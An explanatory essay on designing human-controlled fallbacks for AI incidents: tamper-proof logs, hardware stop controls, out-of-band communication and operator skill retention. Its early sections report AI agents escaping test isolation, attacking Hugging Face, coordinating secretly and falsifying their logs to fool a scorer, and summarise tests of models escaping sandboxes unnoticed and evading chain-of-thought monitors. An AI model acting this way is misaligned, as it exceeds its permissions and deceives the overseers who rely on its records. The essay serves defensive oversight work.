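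In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House wrote of "SI incidents", short for President Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while China's State Council wrote of "AI incidents". The White House said the next round of talks would take place by November, while the Chinese announcement put it in November. These differences may be harmless, but they appeared in texts that both sides had time to prepare. A similar difference in a message about a runaway AI system could matter a great deal. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still in development and said it would cover serious incidents involving each country's models.

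A working line is useless if nobody answers it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. Regular test messages would help build that habit and show whether the equipment works.

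A hotline between two governments for AI incidents needs to work without AI more than most hotlines do, because the incident might involve forged messages from officials or a model that has broken into ordinary networks. In 2025, an impostor used AI to imitate Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, in messages to three foreign ministers. The two governments could guard against both dangers with a dedicated text link, people on duty at each end and code lists exchanged in person. AI could still give the duty officer a first translation within seconds, as long as the original stays on the screen and a human translator reads it before anyone acts.

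## Watching and stopping AI without relying on AI

The duty officers at each end of a line for AI incidents would need to know what an AI system had done and whether it was still running. In July 2026, OpenAI took about a week to discover that its AI agents had broken into another company's systems.

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems, and intended most of the agents to work alone and without internet access. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

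The agents also tampered with the logs of their own actions because they thought an automatic scorer would otherwise notice their cheating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 7 per cent of the transcripts they studied were falsified, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

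Some staff had seen warning signs. In late May, a team noticed an agent using the message board, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not see its significance. They closed the weaknesses they knew about and let the tests resume. On 19 July, a security alert about unusual use of credentials led to the investigation that uncovered the attack. The same day, agents gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers.

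### Four functions to protect

A laboratory needs four functions to keep working when the AI it supervises is faulty or untrustworthy:

| Function | What it must do | How it can come to depend on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Show what the AI actually did | An AI writes the logging software, or agents can edit the logs |
| Alarms | Alert a person in time to act | Another model reads the logs and decides what to report |
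| Stop controls | Halt the AI and keep it halted | The stop command passes through software that the AI maintains |
| Staff communication | Let people confer and give orders | Staff use a chat service that agents can read and post in |

This dependence can build up without anyone deciding on it. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. It also estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a critic has criticised the company over the 26 per cent figure, but that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, regards such use of AI as ordinary business.

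These figures do not measure how much of the logging and alarm software Claude writes. But engineers who direct AI to write nearly everything else have little reason to write a logging service by hand unless somebody tells them to.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) report in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that AI monitors, often built from a developer's own models, are now the main oversight of agents working inside AI companies. A monitor related to the agent it watches may share its blind spots, since models tend to make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) even includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment of the risk from its models.

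### What METR made of Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. In METR's October review of this claim, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought it was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

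The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

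*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that part of Anthropic's argument rests on its monitors having found nothing seriously wrong. That is reassuring only to the extent that the monitors would have caught a serious problem. Suppose, to use invented figures, that there is a 10 per cent chance of a serious problem before anyone looks. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1 per cent if the monitors would catch such a problem nine times in ten, but only to about 7 per cent if they would catch it three times in ten.

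### What AI monitors are starting to miss

An AI monitor can read an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) judged that oversight methods largely worked for current systems, but its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* also identified more than twenty ways those methods could get worse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that by December many of the properties that make monitoring work were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

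One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, cites AISI figures showing that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without written working. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, also expect that models will become harder to monitor by their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

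AISI also told models to break out of simulated test environments while a monitor watched only their actions. In the most weakly protected environment, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

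These results weaken the case for relying on AI monitors alone, but they do not show that simpler checks would do better. A fixed rule can't interpret written reasoning, and it is usually applied to the same actions that the monitor in this test failed to recognise as an escape.

### Software independence

Election officials already have a way to check a result without trusting the software that produced it. In 2006, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and John Wack, of the US standards agency NIST, proposed that voting systems should be software-independent, meaning that an undetected fault in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the election outcome.

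The definition allows the software to have faults, and even to produce the wrong winner, as long as people can find out. A touchscreen machine that stores votes only in its memory does not meet the definition, because a fault that switches votes also changes the only record of them. A scanner that counts hand-marked paper ballots does, because people can count the paper again. Rivest and Wack also defined a stronger version, in which officials can correct the outcome without rerunning the election.

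A full hand count is slow, so some officials use a risk-limiting audit instead. It limits the chance of letting a wrong outcome stand, for example to 5 per cent. One kind works like this:

1. Officials store the ballots securely and check that there are as many ballots as people who voted.
2. They fix the scanners' record of every ballot before anyone knows which ballots they will check.
3. They choose ballots at random. Colorado, the first US state to run these audits statewide, starts the selection by rolling dice in public.
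4. People read the chosen ballots and compare them with the scanners' records.
5. If everything matches, they stop after a number of ballots set in advance. If not, they check more, and if necessary count every ballot by hand.

The number of ballots depends on the margin. Suppose the scanners report that one candidate won by 55 per cent to 45, a margin *m* of 0.10. Misreading one ballot can change the margin by at most two votes, so if the reported winner did not really win, the scanners must have misread at least *m*/2, or 5 per cent, of the ballots. To keep the chance of missing this below 5 per cent, the number of matching ballots *n* must satisfy the formula for failure-free tests, with *m*/2 in place of *p*:

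*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *m*/2) ≈ 6/*m*

which comes to 59 ballots. If the scanners provide only totals, people have to read enough ballots for the sample itself to confirm the winner, which takes many more.

| Winning margin | Ballots to compare with scanner records, if all match | Average number to read if there are only totals |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 29 | about 150 |
| 10 points | 59 | about 610 |
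| 2 points | 299 | about 15,000 |

The size of the electorate barely matters. With a 10-point margin, 59 matching ballots are enough for a town or for a whole country.

A paper audit doesn't work if the software it checks can also write on the paper. In a 2020 study by Matthew Bernhard and colleagues, voters in a mock election used machines that printed their ballots with one vote changed. Only about 7 per cent told a poll worker that something was wrong. An audit would have missed the changed votes, because the scanners read the printed ballots correctly.

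### Logs that the AI cannot rewrite

For AI agents, the equivalent of a paper ballot is a record that the agents can neither write nor change. A laboratory could build one as follows:

1. A separate machine sits between the agents and everything they can reach, and records each command as it passes.
2. The machine saves the records to write-once storage, which accepts new records but does not let anyone change or delete old ones before a set date. Nobody who manages the agents' computers has an administrator account there.
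3. Every hour, the machine calculates a short code from the new records and the previous code. Changing an old record would change every later code. A person prints the latest code and gives a copy to somebody outside the company.
4. After the AI monitor has given its verdict on the day's actions, people pick some at random and judge them without seeing that verdict.
5. Staff compare the number of recorded commands with the number that the receiving systems logged, to find out whether any are missing.

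The recording machine still runs software, which an AI might have written and proved correct. That is acceptable as long as a fault would show up, for example as a mismatch in the counts. The hourly codes reveal only changes made after the recording. They cannot detect a record that was false from the start, so the laboratory should not rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

Sampling is much weaker here than in an election. The scanners in the example had to misread 5 per cent of the ballots to change the winner, but an agent may need only one action to do serious damage. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, and people check 3,000 of them and find nothing wrong. The 3/*p* rule for failure-free tests lets them be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one action in 1,000 is harmful. There could still be nearly 1,000 harmful actions a day, and any particular one has a 0.3 per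 cent chance of being in the sample. At two minutes per action, the checking would take 100 hours.

Sampling works better when misbehaviour is widespread. If 1 per cent of a day's actions had involved the message board at OpenAI, a random sample of 300 would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. To catch rarer events, a fixed rule can flag every action of certain dangerous types, such as changing who has access to a system. If there are only 200 of these a day, people can read them all.

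Another advantage of election audits is that anyone can watch them, whereas an AI laboratory keeps its logs secret, partly for good reasons. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR acknowledged that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Depositing the hourly codes with an outside body would help a little. The codes reveal nothing about the company's research, but an investigator could later use them to check that nobody had altered the logs.

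### Stop controls

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, and ignore or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. These requirements were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as safety components in electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

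Article 14 does not require the stop button to work independently of the AI system. An on-screen button controlled by the AI's own software might therefore comply, even though a fault in that software could disable it. A coding agent in an AI laboratory is also not, as such, on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

Cutting the power is the most reliable way to stop an AI system in a single data centre, but switching off the mains is not enough, because batteries take over immediately and generators start soon afterwards. A stop button therefore has to open breakers between the batteries and the servers, which stops the servers whatever their software is doing. The button's wiring has to be separate from the data centre's network.

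Cutting power to the servers also stops everything else running on them, which might include a hospital's records. Investigators also lose whatever was in the machines' working memory. The model's files remain on disk, and scheduled jobs may start again when the power returns, so staff should lock the breakers open until they have checked what will restart. Disconnecting the servers from the network is often a better first step. It contains the AI and preserves the evidence, if staff can do it out-of-band, over a path separate from the network the AI uses.

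Neither measure does much about copies running elsewhere. A company that serves many customers runs copies of its model in many buildings. Cloud services often restart lost jobs at another site, so cutting the power at one may only move the work. If a company has to stop copies at 50 sites and each stop control works 99 per cent of the time, all 50 stop only about 61 per cent of the time. Once a company has published a model's files, it can't switch off the copies that other people run.

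Stopping the model may not stop what it has already started. The agents in the July incident ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers. Cutting OpenAI's power would have stopped the agents, but only Hugging Face could have stopped any program still running on its servers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents.

A company can make the AI copies it runs easier to stop by having their permissions expire. Each site could need a new digital key every hour, and a small fixed program would issue the keys only while a physical switch at headquarters was on. Copies would lose access if the switch was off or the connection failed, much as the reactor in Westinghouse's design shuts down when the pulses stop. Some copies would stop unnecessarily, and the method would not affect a copy running on someone else's computers without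 the key check.

### Communication during an incident

The people deciding whether to stop an AI need to talk without it reading or imitating their messages. OpenAI and Anthropic both rely mainly on the workplace chat service Slack, according to *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Testers simulating an attack got into Anthropic's Slack through weaknesses in other companies' products. An intruder with that access could follow the response to an incident as it happened, and an AI agent with a Slack account might be able to do the same without breaking in.

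A laboratory can prepare for this cheaply with a few phones on an outside network, a paper list of numbers that includes other companies' security teams, and code words to verify callers. It should also decide in advance who can order a stop and make sure any employee can reach that person. Even with a secure phone, the team that saw the message board in May would have needed to know whom to call.

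### Why AI monitors are unavoidable

Supporters of AI monitoring can point out that people cannot keep up with the volume of AI activity. Reading the 70,000 messages from the July incident at 30 seconds each would take one person about 15 working weeks. If agents took a million actions a day and each took ten seconds to review, a laboratory would need about 350 full-time reviewers. Those reviewers would also be too late to prevent much of the harm, since an agent can act within seconds.

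Fixed rules are fast enough, but they cannot take into account why an agent used a command, and the same command may be routine maintenance or the start of a theft. A rule strict enough to catch most thefts would also block a lot of legitimate work, and staff would soon want to switch it off. An AI monitor can consider the task and the agent's reasoning. For example, AI monitors helped OpenAI discover that serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents had increased during training, which a simple count of network traffic might not have shown.

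The money for human readers could also pay for better monitors. OpenAI is putting much more computing power into monitoring its models' reasoning, and wants safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

This is a convincing case for using AI in the primary channel, since someone who refused to use AI monitors today would miss most of what those monitors catch. It is a much weaker case for having no fallback. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI monitor misses 10 per cent of harmful actions and a set of simple rules misses 80 per cent, independently. Together they miss 8 per cent, only slightly less than the monitor alone. But if a bad update disables the monitor, the rules still catch 20 per cent of harmful actions, where a system without them would catch none.

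That is a poor fallback compared with the gas bell, which misses about one leak in a hundred. Gas leaks are easier to detect because they have a simple physical sign, which an agent's misbehaviour often lacks. Non-AI checks are therefore most useful for questions that can be answered without understanding what the agents are doing.

### Counts, rate limits and random samples

AI monitors may not be watching every agent. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's risk report includes an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. A better AI monitor doesn't help if nobody has connected it to the agents. A short fixed program can check for this by comparing the list of agents using computing power with the list of agents under monitoring, and alerting a person if they differ.

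Counts can also reveal unusual activity, but somebody has to investigate the cause. On 4 July, two weeks before the alert that exposed the attack, OpenAI's agents used a shared server so heavily that it went down. A limit on each agent's requests could have alerted staff earlier. But OpenAI's staff did notice the outage and still let the tests resume without understanding what the agents had been doing.

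Rate limits can reduce harm even if nobody notices the problem. For example, if a model's files take up one terabyte and only 10 gigabytes a day can leave the building, copying them out takes 100 days. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025. They do little to stop a short harmful command, which uses almost no bandwidth.

Cutting off internet access altogether is simpler still. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in its own tests had taken action against real people. It paused its riskiest tests, then tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An agent that doesn't need the internet for its task should have no physical connection to it, because a setting that blocks access can be wrong.

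Random samples are most useful for checking the AI monitor itself. If people read a random 3,000 of the actions that the monitor passed and find six harmful ones, then about 2,000 of every million actions it passes are probably harmful. AISI used a related method to check a monitor that detects cheating in its tests. Staff identified examples of cheating by hand, measured how many the monitor missed, and treated the monitor's totals as lower bounds.

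This only works if the readers can recognise a harmful action. An engineer who has not written or repaired such software for a year may be worse at this than the monitor.

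## People as the fallback

Many plans call for people to take over if the AI fails. Manual operation is a fallback channel like any other, and it needs controls that work without the AI and enough people on site who know what to do and have permission to do it. Their knowledge is the hardest part to check, because it can fade even while the same people stay in the same jobs.

### The ironies of automation

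*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of this problem. It points out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, who then get little practice but have to step in at the hardest moments.

When experienced operators change a setting by hand, they make a few moves and the process settles smoothly at its new level, whereas beginners overshoot and correct repeatedly. Experienced operators who have spent a long time only watching may perform like beginners, and they usually take over when something has already gone wrong.

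Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Those who controlled a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over from an automatic system without warning has to act before they can do this. Watching more closely isn't a realistic solution, because even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it.

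Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and an automatic response where people would have only seconds to act. In other cases, operators could run the process by hand for a short part of each shift or practise on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so the training should teach general strategies as well as fixed responses. The most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because operators rarely have to step in.

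Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have those skills. The paper was an argument based on earlier research and did not measure how much skill people lose. Studies of pilots and doctors have since tried to measure this.

### What airline pilots kept and what faded

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots averaged about 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and counted significant errors.

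The pilots could still handle the aircraft. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells them how to steer switched off. With both off, the 16 pilots strayed off course on one of 48 course assignments during the arrival phase. They missed their assigned speed on 7 of 48 occasions, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could have been due to chance.

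The pilots did much worse at keeping track of where they were and what came next. When they had to navigate with older radio equipment instead of the flight computer, only one completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum height. Nearly all of them could still tune the equipment and fly to a radio station, so the errors were not simply a matter of forgetting how to operate it.

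The researchers also made instruments fail without the usual computer warning. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned height. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and eight of them did so at least four times. Pilots who had practised handling puzzling instruments in airline training did no better, possibly because that training covered only a few familiar failures.

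The study had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group from less automated aircraft, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. However, the pattern matches a 1971 experiment in which pilots kept their handling skills after four months without flying but lost much of their ability to remember procedures and keep track of the flight. Casner and colleagues found that pilots whose thoughts wandered more often also made more navigation errors. Closely following what the automation does may therefore help preserve these skills, although the more attentive pilots may have been better to begin with.

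This suggests that chemical plant operators need practice at working out which valve to turn more than practice at turning valves. If the instructor announces the fault at the start of a drill, the operators don't practice diagnosing it, which is the part people are most likely to get wrong.

### Colonoscopies with and without AI

The most widely discussed evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced AI to point out growths on the screen, then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the clinics introduced AI with 648 from AI-off days in the three months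 after.

The 19 doctors, all very experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before they started using AI and in 22.4 per cent afterwards, on days when they worked without it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

Other explanations are possible. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period. Those patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the researchers did not record. With the AI on, the clinics found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, which was also below the earlier 28.4 per cent, though that difference could have been due to chance. Either a change in the patients or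 a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for could explain both drops. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) did not dispute the result but called it "skill reallocation" in a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and give more attention to the rest. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills it would need when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommended scheduled practice without AI and separate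 records of how doctors perform with and without it. In a reply printed beside the letter, three of the original researchers described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and asked for rigorous trials.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

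| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only clear change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while the AI was on. But for the experienced doctors, the statistical uncertainty allows for a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, which would be nearly as large as the one in Poland.

The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors alternated between working with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors lost it permanently. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. That would be reassuring for a long outage but less so for a sudden one, because doctors could perform poorly in the first week without it showing in an average over a hundred examinations.

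The other evidence is thin and mixed. A three-year study described by Pedersen and colleagues found that detection without AI did not decline, but doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better later. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. It is plausible that AI erodes some skills, but nobody knows how quickly, so a hospital or plant would do better to measure its own staff's skills than to rely on the Polish figure.

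### Restoring Ukraine's power by hand

On 23 December 2015, hackers took over the control computers of three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The hackers also wiped computers, flooded a call centre with fake calls and corrupted the devices that carried commands to the breakers, so the control rooms could not close the breakers remotely.

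The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and power was back within one to six hours. This worked because the breakers were undamaged, the companies had kept the manual controls when they added remote control, and enough of their staff knew how to use those controls. A more automated company might have had fewer crews or no manual controls at its substations.

The task also suited people because the crews had to return a known set of switches to a known position, and the situation was not quickly getting worse while they drove. Running without remote control was a bigger burden than restoring power, since the control centres were still not fully working more than two months later. No AI was involved, and crews would find it much harder to replace a system that adjusts thousands of settings every minute.

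### Three months cut off from outside networks

Governments have begun asking companies to prepare for outages of this length. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) asks operators of essential services to be able to keep those services going for three months with their vital control systems cut off from all other networks, and to be able to rebuild those systems completely. American guidance under the same name calls for operators to be able to run in isolation for weeks to months.

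The purpose is to keep hackers out during a crisis. But isolation also breaks automated processes that cross the boundary, and the guidance expects people to do most of that work by hand. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and partner agencies in other countries published more detailed advice. It illustrates isolation in stages with an imaginary electricity company:

1. Stop staff who work remotely from reaching the control systems.
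2. Stop remote access from the company's own offices.
3. Cut all links between the control systems and other systems.
4. Cut the less important links to other control systems, including those of partner companies.
5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

The company should decide in advance what would trigger each step. It should also agree on how much service, for example in megawatts, it has to maintain for customers such as hospitals and military bases, because manual operation may not be able to support everyone. The agencies recommend keeping a paper copy of the plan and periodically isolating all the vital systems together, since testing them one at a time can miss a shared dependency.

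Full isolation isn't feasible everywhere, especially at widely scattered sites that depend on a phone company's network. Isolated systems also miss security updates, and staff have to carry data in on memory sticks that may be infected.

CI Fortify does not cover whether staff can work without AI. An isolation test cuts off any AI that runs on a supplier's computers, but a model inside the isolated network keeps running. A plant with AI alarm software on its own network could therefore pass the test even if its operators could not manage without the software. To find out whether they can, the plant needs an AI-off drill, in which staff run a function with its AI tools switched off.

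### Proving 72 hours without AI

One proposal from the AI safety community would formally require an institution to show that it could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and with its current staff. The proposal applies the idea to a chemical plant.

Three kinds of event would trigger the switch. The AI may show signs of trouble, such as corrupted inputs or unstable control. The plant may be approaching the limits at which its protection system would shut it down. Or people may have reason to distrust the AI, for example because its advice conflicts with what an operator can see or because security staff suspect a break-in. In each case, the AI would immediately lose control of the process and could at most give advice.

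Any operator at the controls could declare an AI emergency without waiting for the AI team. The shift supervisor would decide how long to keep the AI off and whether to shut the plant down. Security staff would investigate, but could not veto an urgent safety decision.

The plant would also set a time limit, for instance 30 minutes, for reaching stable manual control after switching off the AI, and test whether it could meet that limit. After an emergency, engineers would have to find the cause and check the model and its data before switching the AI back on. At first, the AI would only advise the people running the plant, so that managers could see whether staff could recognize and reject bad advice.

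Much of this resembles established practice in process safety, and naming who has authority and agreeing on triggers are sensible whatever the exact numbers. But there is no evidence that 72 hours is a better target than 24, or that 30 minutes is achievable in a plant that has used AI for years. The supporting example is an imagined exercise in which a junior operator realises that they have never run the unit without its AI. It is also unknown how often staff need to practise. Bainbridge's hands-on period in every shift might produce very different results from one drill a year.

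A useful drill would record how long the crew took to stabilise the plant, how many faults they diagnosed correctly, and how many mistakes they made compared with a normal shift. It should include an unfamiliar fault and the newest operators, who may have no manual experience. An instructor can leave the AI running with its screen hidden from the crew and step in if they miss something dangerous. The plant's other protections should stay in place.

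Drills are better at finding problems than at proving that a crew is reliable. By the 3/*p* rule for failure-free tests, a plant would need about 30 drills without a failure to show that a crew fails less than one time in ten. At one drill every three months, that would take seven and a half years, and some of the crew would have left by then. An institution asked to "prove" that it can run for 72 hours therefore can't do so with drills alone, but one failed drill is enough to show that the plan doesn't work.

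### How many people a control room needs

Skill is no help if there are too few people. The number of operators needed at one time is roughly

*N* = *r* × *t* / (60 × *u*)

rounded up, where *r* is the number of alarms an hour, *t* the minutes each one takes and *u* the share of their time that operators can spend on alarms. Alarms arrive in bursts and operators have other work, so a value of 0.6 for *u* is reasonable.

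Consider a hypothetical plant with 60 alarms an hour. Its AI handles 54 and passes on six, which take an operator three minutes each, so one operator is enough. The plant employs five people to keep one on duty around the clock for months, allowing for days off, holidays and illness. Two people could cover three days by alternating 12-hour shifts.

| Situation | Alarms an hour | Minutes each | Operators on duty | Staff for 72 hours | Staff for three months |
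|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| AI off, staff in practice | 60 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| AI off, staff out of practice | 60 | 4 | 7 | 14 | 35 |
| AI off, critical alarms only | 15 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

Five operators can't handle every alarm at the plant by hand for even three days. If they handle only a short list of critical alarms, chosen in advance by a fixed rule, they can manage for three days but not for three months. Until a second operator arrives, the first has to work without a pause to keep up.

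Operators are also most likely to need the AI during a disturbance. If critical alarms then come five times as fast, at 75 an hour, the plant needs nine operators just to handle the short list. Two operators can handle only 18 critical alarms an hour, so the plan should have them start shutting the process down if the rate stays above that. If shutting down would itself endanger people, the plant needs a standby controller or more staff.

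Borrowing operators from a neighbouring plant may work if one site has a problem, but not if the same AI supplier has failed everywhere. Waymo's remote assistants faced a similar problem in San Francisco, where they could not help hundreds of cars at once. The Australian Signals Directorate expects organisations to compete for outside engineers and suppliers in a crisis. A shortage of people, as much as of skill, may therefore help explain why so few respondents to the industrial security survey said they could run their plants by hand for more than two days.

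### A reserve of critical workers

A country could keep trained people available for many employers at once. *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (Price, 2026), a commentary for the research organisation RAND, argues for this because nobody knows when AI will replace particular jobs. If a career seems about to vanish, students won't pay to train for it, and employers may stop training people too. Either could leave a country short of essential workers before AI can do the work. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, advice that looks premature ten years later.

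Price draws a warning from the history of COBOL, an old programming language that still runs many government systems although few young programmers learn it. When 24 million American workers lost their jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment payments going. Price wants governments to support training, record what experienced workers know, and help people in essential jobs keep their skills.

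A reserve of trained people could be expensive, and their skills could soon be obsolete. Training them on controls that plants are about to replace would be a waste. The COBOL example partly supports this objection, since the states could have modernised their systems instead, as Price recognises. A list of retired operators may also give false comfort. The pilots in the 1971 experiment lost much of their grasp of procedures after four months away, so reservists would need regular practice, ideally at the plant where they would work.

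Despite these problems, it makes sense to keep a small reserve of workers for specific jobs. Employers have little reason to keep spare workers for a job people can learn in a week. But if training takes two years and the service can't stop for more than a few days, they need to train people before the AI fails. The case is strongest for jobs like running a water plant or restoring a power network, as long as the manual controls are still there. Governments could review the list of reserve jobs every year and drop a job once its equipment is gone or another fallback has passed realistic tests.

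LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* proposes a different kind of reserve, a National AI Reserve Corps of security-cleared technical experts whom the US government could call on in an AI crisis. They could help find out what had gone wrong with a model, but they would not know how to run a water plant by hand, so a country might need both kinds of reserve.

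## What backups cost and when they make things worse

Most reserve operators, spare radios and backup alarms will never save anyone, and the money spent on them could have gone into improving the main system. A few safeguards have caused accidents.

### What an owner pays for

The purchase price can be the smallest part of the cost. Here are some invented yearly figures for a wired gas detector, a relay and bells in the control room and the compressor building:

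| Cost | Per year |
|---|---|
| Equipment, $20,000 spread over 20 years | $1,000 |
| Testing and calibration | $2,000 |
| Training and drills | $1,000 |
| One false evacuation every two years, at $4,000 each | $2,000 |
| Total | $6,000 |

Requiring backups can also delay upgrades, and that delay is harder to price. NEI, the American nuclear trade association, complains that compulsory diverse backups, which are meant to make new controls safer, need so much extra equipment, engineering and maintenance that they discourage plants from replacing old systems. As a result, worn-out controls can stay in service.

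A backup can also give attackers another way in. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 American states. Many of the affected devices had default passwords or no password, or should not have been on the internet. Unlike the wired bell, which has no remote connection, a spare modem that lets engineers in when the main link fails can easily end up exposed in the same way.

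An unnecessary shutdown can cost more than the equipment that triggered it. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that shuts down for a day loses 24,000 megawatt-hours of output, worth nearly $1 million at $40 per megawatt-hour.

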